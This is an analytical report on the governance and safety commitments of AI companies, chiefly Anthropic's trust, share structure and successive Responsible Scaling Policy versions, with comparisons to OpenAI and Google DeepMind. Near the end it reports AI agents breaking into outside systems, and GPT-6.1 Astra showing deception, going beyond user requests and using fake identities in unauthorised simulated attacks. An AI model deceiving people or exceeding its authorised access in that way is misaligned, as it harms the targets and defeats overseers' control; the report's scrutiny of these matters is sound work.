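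The founders' 50.1% now further protects the trust from outside shareholders, who cannot reach even a bare majority in a general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority. But it does not protect the trust from the founders, who are the people the trust is most likely to need to overrule. No general vote against the trust could pass without their support.

### What the trust can decide about safety

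The trust's most direct powers over AI development come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the version in force since July 2026, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions. For most models, they approve a risk report, decide whether development or release can go ahead, and only then send their decision to the board and the trust.

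One important exception concerns models that Anthropic considers highly dangerous but wants to proceed with on the grounds that rivals' models would create much of the same danger anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trust a veto when competition is most likely to distort management's judgement. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls in interpreting the policy, so management has considerable influence over whether the veto applies.

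The trust can also request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added these powers in April 2026. They are useful because the trustees have no laboratory of their own and would otherwise depend on staff who report to management. But the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust, so it could remove the veto even if the trustees objected. The trustees' remedy would be to replace directors, which takes longer than objecting to a single release.

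*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop some company decisions. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped any. Anthropic delayed a training run shortly after the listing, but its chief executive announced the delay and gave no indication that the trust had forced it. The trustees may have changed management's mind in private. Management may also hold back bad proposals because it expects the trust to refuse them. Outsiders could judge the trust's influence better if it published how often it had requested a review, withheld approval or objected to a change in the policy.

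### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. The founders hold their majority through a single Class F share, which carries no right to profits and belongs to a company owned by all seven founders. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if the number of founders in their company stays below three for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, making it hard for a new owner to replace the directors quickly.

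Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's clear warning to investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Many investors accept such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This suggests that founders can keep control at little financial cost, though most of those founders presumably wanted profit as much as their investors did.

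Anthropic's message about its mission was more ambiguous. In its share prospectus, it told investors that it must balance their returns against the public benefit, and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz finds that the filing plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company will not slow development unilaterally, and its core plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is written partly to defend against future lawsuits, so its wording is a poor guide to what directors will do. Still, an investor who relied on it would expect Anthropic to keep up with its competitors.

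Voting rules cannot remove financial pressure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale. It also had roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.2 billion, slightly less than the commitments due that year, even before other expenses.

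In the short term, the listing could make caution easier, because the new money would cover those payments even if a release were late. But in the longer term, Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for capacity it has already ordered. A director who cares only about the mission would still have to consider whether a long delay could leave the company unable to pay its suppliers.

Some of those suppliers are now shareholders too. The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but some of their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these arrangements contain no evidence that a supplier has used its rights to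 pressure the company. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer of jobs and computing power helped reverse the board's decision.

The founders also have a large financial interest. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation for any future haste, but the founders would still have a reason to want a higher share price, since it would also increase the amount they could give away.

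### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, before the laboratory had any comparable protection. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more legal independence. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had considered a structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google rejected the idea, and the talks ended. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

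DeepMind had little bargaining power when it asked Google to give up control, because Google already owned it and paid for its research. In 2019 its parent group waived £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, created their trust while they still controlled the company and investors were competing to buy shares. Google DeepMind may still take safety seriously, but it is part of a conventional company whose shareholders have no comparable public mission to consider.

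### Do these structures drift toward profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to move toward profit even when many shareholders care about other things. In a takeover, for example, each small shareholder can accept a high price, believing that one sale will make no difference. The Harvard Law Review applied the idea to AI companies in 2025. These companies' governance may block takeovers, the usual route, but staff, investors and suppliers can still push them toward profit.

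OpenAI began as a charity, then offered investors capped returns and later uncapped ones as it needed more money. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) argues that OpenAI abandoned its early priorities once it became clear how much profit was possible. She believes that boards chosen by investors will keep producing this result. She proposes giving workers a second chamber with a veto over major decisions, because they understand the technology and often see ethical problems early.

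The events of November 2023 are a serious problem for that proposal. OpenAI's employees, acting almost as one, used their power to reverse the nonprofit's decision. Many of them owned shares, so their financial interests were close to the investors'. Ferreras could reply that the employees had no formal responsibility for the mission and were responding to a crisis that the board had barely explained. Anthropic's employee vote on one director is a small version of her idea and has the same problem, because many of those employees also own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

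Defenders of these structures can point out that drift is not inevitable. The paper discussed by Fortune rates Anthropic's model the better of the two, but finds that Anthropic has not resolved the tension between profit and mission. Anthropic has also ruled out the kind of hostile takeover that Hart and Zingales worried about, at least while the founders remain. Even at OpenAI, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors after management proposed taking that right away.

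It kept that right because OpenAI changed its plan after two state attorneys general objected. That change has lasted for more than a year, whereas when OpenAI's own board overruled its chief executive, staff and investors undid the decision within days. The attorneys general did not need OpenAI's staff to stay or its investors to keep funding it. They also had a legal claim over the charity's assets, which neither state has over Anthropic because it has never belonged to a charity.

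Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". For Anthropic's trust, the hardest such test would be whether to hold back a profitable model that the founders and most employees wanted to release. The trustees could replace three directors without anyone's approval, but those three would not be a majority on a full board of seven.

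## Do companies keep their safety promises when rivals press?

The purpose of a safety framework is for a company to decide what it will do with a dangerous model before it has one, when nobody yet knows how much money the model could make. But the company can also rewrite its framework so that a promise it no longer wants to keep doesn't apply.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest safety promise to track, because Anthropic has published all nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. For more than two years, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind its models, but it no longer does.

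### The promise of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed models of that time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

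Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them. To notice in time, it would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. If a model crossed the warning line just after one test, its effective compute could therefore quadruple before the next and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

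Anthropic promised to stop training if a test gave a warning before the protections were ready, and to check whether the warning was justified. If it was, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If a model had already become too capable for the existing protections, Anthropic would lock away its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Business partners would keep the models they already had during the pause.

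Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not treat a danger as acceptable in its own models just because other companies' models already posed it.

### A wider exception for rivals

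Thirteen months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic accepted much of the reasoning it had rejected. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower the protections it required of itself, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

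An ordinary competitor that skipped a safeguard could now trigger the exception if it posed "a serious risk for the world". The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and left it out of its change log's summary of notable changes. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The exception was still in a footnote, near the end of the main text.

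Anyone who read only the introduction would have expected a pause that did not depend on what others did, because the exception was in the footnotes. Anthropic could have prevented much of the later anger by putting the exception in the introduction.

### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the loss of the implied pause a central change. Anthropic also moved its strictest future protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One is Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least that kind of security once its models could dramatically accelerate AI research.

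The old policy started from strict protections that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. As Williams and Freund explain, the new one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models, and when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, the weaker protections now stay in force instead of the strict ones.

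Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories and stopped mentioning cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability to investigate. It gave no explanation in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in operation. The ASL-3 measures it had activated in May 2025 stayed in place, including access controls, security for model weights, and classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These measures were a real burden on the company, which had expected ASL-3 security alone to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

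| Version | If protections fall behind | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Almost nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic uses temporary protections of equal strength, or withdraws the model and pauses training of similar or stronger ones | Anthropic may lower its requirements if another developer lacks equivalent protections |
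| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic reports the risk and decides whether to continue | The strictest protections depend on rivals adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | The same as in version 3.0 |

### Rules that changed as they came due

Besides the pause, Anthropic changed another rule before it could become a burden. In 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 before training models that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in levels. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's web page of past policy versions did not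 highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked there did discuss it.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards than from the few employees who could steal its weights. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the month when Anthropic first had to meet it.

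The third case concerned AI research. If a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required the company to show in writing how it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming hard and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

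None of these cases shows that a competitor caused the change. A company learns most about a rule when it first tries to apply it, so it will tend to make sensible corrections and convenient ones at the same time. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can revise just before it takes effect.

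### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weaker protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

This argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves safety. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But the model assumes that the slow lab keeps up its safety research and that its rivals respond no worse than the equations predict. Anthropic doubts the first assumption, and although it has a commercial reason to do so, it may still be right.

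The second reason is that the old thresholds gave a company's staff a reason to find its model safe, since declaring it dangerous could force the company to pause. Williams and Freund think this could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic still activated its ASL-3 protections without proof that they were necessary, and it later described the burden as reasonable. At higher levels, the burden of a cautious answer would have been far greater.

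In its account of the change, Anthropic (2026) uses biology as an example of how unclear a model's risk can be. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that an amateur could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

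Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results were too uncertain to make a strong case for action, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher protections were also more than any company could achieve alone. RAND describes Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

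The old policy had successes too. Anthropic says it led to better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's account is persuasive about the difficulty of the highest levels but less so about the threshold for entry-level research, where the old rule required a written safety case that Anthropic could have produced without help from its rivals.

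### What version 3.4 still commits to

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to keep a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

Its promises to delay development are now in Appendix A, which covers three scenarios:

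| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
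| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two scenarios do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead. The second scenario requires strong protections at every competitor with a highly capable model, so one careless company among them rules it out. Anthropic would be in the position of the careful lab with a hasty rival in the two-lab example, which had the lowest expected payoff, and nothing in Appendix A would require it to wait.

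Anthropic calls these commitments limited and says it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It delayed a training run in November. But any company is free to pause, and Anthropic has not promised to do so in these other circumstances.

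"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the standard if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is a plausible reason. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading only about a quarter of the company's research in August.

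Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if it only kept research from slowing down. Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI's improvement of AI starts to run away, and a steady pace would not be a sign of that. But a steady pace could still be too fast for safety work to keep up with, and it could depend heavily on AI systems that few people can check.

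### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

To compensate for the weaker promises, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover released models and some internal ones, and explain how each model could cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it argues that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, it must describe those rivals' models and protections, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

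This lets Anthropic admit that a model is dangerous without automatically having to stop. Such an admission could help regulators but would probably attract much less attention than a pause.

The reports can also become out of date. Since July, they have described the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered the company only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. With six months between reports, a reader could be relying on seven-month-old information. The problem is reduced because Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

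In a February report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer that saw some unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still have been low. But the criticism concerned the same area in which Anthropic had just removed its lower threshold. METR could dispute the reasoning only because Anthropic had set it out, which is a benefit of the new system.

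The other document, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public. The roadmap describes them as a "forcing function", meaning a public target that makes departments cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

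The early results are good by Anthropic's own account. By 2 April, it had launched ambitious security research projects and finished a report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, it met a goal for testing its safeguards against misuse. The goal was for its internal testers to find more ways around the safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. That is more demanding than launching projects, which a company can do before they produce anything.

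A goal with a date is easier to check than a promise to pause in circumstances that may never arise. But Anthropic faces only embarrassment if it misses such a goal, and it both sets the goals and grades its own progress.

### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added other measures, which is the option they prefer.

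They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while pausing would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Their concern is limited because they already thought a pause was unlikely and knew about the exception.

Others lost trust in Anthropic. Many people had understood the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The promise could therefore help Anthropic's reputation with recruits, customers and legislators for about 29 months, and Anthropic gave it up before keeping it required a sacrifice. Anthropic did adopt real protections during that time, so the policy was not just for show. But people who relied on the pause now have good reason to trust the next promise less.

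Other companies may also treat the change as permission to weaken their own rules. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. A company could copy the looser commitments and leave out the Risk Reports. Williams and Freund therefore think the overall effect depends partly on what competitors do.

The most practical objection is that Anthropic evaluates itself. For many of the higher risks, the policy now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety instead of listing the protections it needs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains, "They decide what is a good argument". Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily, and its Trust can request others but had not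 done so for the August report.

Staff can provide another check, but Anthropic has narrowed it. In version 3.0, the company promised the full reports to all employees with ordinary clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 people, while the rest receive a lightly edited copy. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the need to protect sensitive information.

Williams and Freund suggest several commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. These would be a small burden compared with a pause. A company might refuse to pause alone because of the collective action problem, but that problem does not explain a refusal to promise a minimum number of safety staff.

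### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

Anthropic's competitors also allowed themselves to change their safety commitments in response to one another. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

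The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. The company says that one developer's precautions to protect frontier models are worth much less if others do not take them. It adds that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Google DeepMind's because an outsider could look for the public announcement and compare OpenAI's safeguards with the careless developer's. Google DeepMind's wording gives an outsider no clear event to look for. Anthropic's version 2.0 fell between the two, since it required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk publicly but not to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer.

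Even OpenAI's clause sets a low minimum. Suppose three companies' safeguards each block 90% of dangerous requests, and one company cuts its figure to 50%. The others could then drop to 51% and still be more protective than that company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would judge whether it was met. Under Anthropic's upleveling commitment, by contrast, a competitor's better safeguard gives Anthropic a reason to improve, but the commitment applies only when the improvement is affordable.

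### Scoring companies on their promises

Researchers have tried to measure compliance across the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses companies' public disclosures to score them on eight commitments they began making to the Biden administration in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks themselves, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade companies using public sources and a survey.

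| Study | Companies | Results | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | Average a little over 50%; highest 83% (OpenAI) | Security of model weights: average 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Safety frameworks | 12 | From 8% to 35% | Among the weakest: numerical limits on acceptable risk, and thresholds for pausing development |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | From C+ to D−; three companies in the C range and five in the D range | Plans for controlling AI more capable than people: no grade above D |

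The scores are not comparable because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues measure the extent to which companies show that they have kept fairly modest promises. Stelling and colleagues compare the promises themselves with an ideal, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score 35%. They calculate that a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying one another, without new research.

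The frameworks already scored low on pausing thresholds before Anthropic dropped its implied pause, which was the best-known example.

All three studies depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the security score shows the problem most clearly. A company that protects its weights well may score zero if it doesn't disclose how, even though it may have good reason to keep those details from attackers. Publishing a detailed plan can earn a good score even if the company's staff do not follow it. OpenAI scored high in 2025, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The study could not have predicted the break-in because it did not test whether OpenAI's monitoring worked.

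A company's disclosure scores can improve while its safety promises get weaker. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy brought more public reporting and fewer binding commitments. It would probably score higher than the previous version in a study that counts published documents, and would score lower in one that looks for a commitment to pause.

Most evidence about how companies behave comes from the companies themselves or their former employees. After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of it in four ways. It had finished one set of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design tests in one field around the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests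 from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also made the rule easier to keep.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

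OpenAI had not published figures that would let outsiders check the pledge. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years, and OpenAI could let the share fall that low without breaking the pledge.

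## When have companies given up time or revenue for safety?

A company that loosens its written promises may still act carefully in practice. Four times in 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI accepted a loss and cited safety or the risk of misuse. The strength of each case as evidence of caution depends on what the company lost and whether it had other reasons to act the same way.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | For how long | Did a written rule require it? |
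|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government work | No fixed end | Yes, but Anthropic wrote it and could have changed it |
| April: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | General sales of its most capable model | About nine weeks, until it sold a similar model with safeguards | No |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship release planned for October | Two to seven weeks, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra | No such rule is publicly known |
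| November: Anthropic delays its next training run | An earlier start on its next generation of models | At least six weeks | No |

As far as the public record shows, each company's own management made the decision, and no regulator, court or outside evaluator ordered it.

### Limits on military use

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused the day before.

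President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage US systems. Anthropic could lose far more than the contract, because military contractors might also have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Its executives told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

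Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation made under a different law. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while the cases continued.

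Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its agreement included limits similar to Anthropic's, and after criticism it added more explicit wording on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have influenced OpenAI's terms.

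The contract itself was a small loss. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $200 million about every 26 hours. The refusal also brought publicity, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, and the threatened losses were much larger than the contract. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue to keep a limit on how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would slow development, because refusing a customer does not make a developer's research fall behind its rivals'.

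### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

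Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company had rewritten that policy six weeks earlier, dropping the implied promise to pause and any mention of cyber operations, the area in which it was now showing restraint.

A shortage of computing power is a plausible alternative explanation. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic priced it at five times its previous flagship. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers, it gave up little revenue by restricting access. However, the high price would already have limited demand, and Anthropic could have sold access to anyone willing to pay it. Instead, it chose participants largely for their role in securing software, which a shortage doesn't explain. Many of them were also valuable business customers, so the programme probably helped Anthropic's reputation with the companies it most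 wanted to sell to.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger to advertise the model. It probably welcomed the publicity, but it also gave up about nine weeks of general sales.

OpenAI responded within about a week with a version of GPT-5.4 for cybersecurity work, which it also offered only to vetted users. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given Anthropic about nine weeks to prepare those safeguards and given defenders a head start, as a temporary restriction should.

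### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks after their agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). These pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because the companies were responding to public failures that they had to investigate anyway.

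OpenAI's next decision, which it confirmed on 28 September, was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not yet caused a public incident, and the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

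The timing was bad for business. OpenAI had to explain the missing model the day before DevDay, its event for software developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

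Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considers the theory that OpenAI scrapped the model to make its technology look powerful and finds it weak, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which also counts against the theory.

Legal exposure is a better alternative explanation. OpenAI's agents had already breached Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. If OpenAI had released a model that it had found deceptive in testing, the results could have become evidence against it after the next incident. If so, the decision was partly self-interested, but the threat of legal action was also working as an oversight layer.

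OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapping" suggests. Jackson notes that the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept the most expensive part of its investment. It also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, an older model. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In some of them, it used fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI held back a new product because of its behaviour, but withdrawing one that customers already relied on would have been a harder test of its willingness to give up revenue for safety.

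### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic announced three other restrictions with it. It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this wait an experiment.

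The release pause had probably cost Anthropic little by early December. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and that customers kept access to all its current models. The pause will become expensive if it lasts long enough for rivals to overtake the major releases Anthropic made in September, October and November. Rojas adds that OpenAI and Google have continued to update their models frequently.

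The training delay might not be a sacrifice. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it normally would. Anthropic could also use the chips to serve paying customers. Outsiders would need its original schedule and records of how it used its chips to rule out these possibilities.

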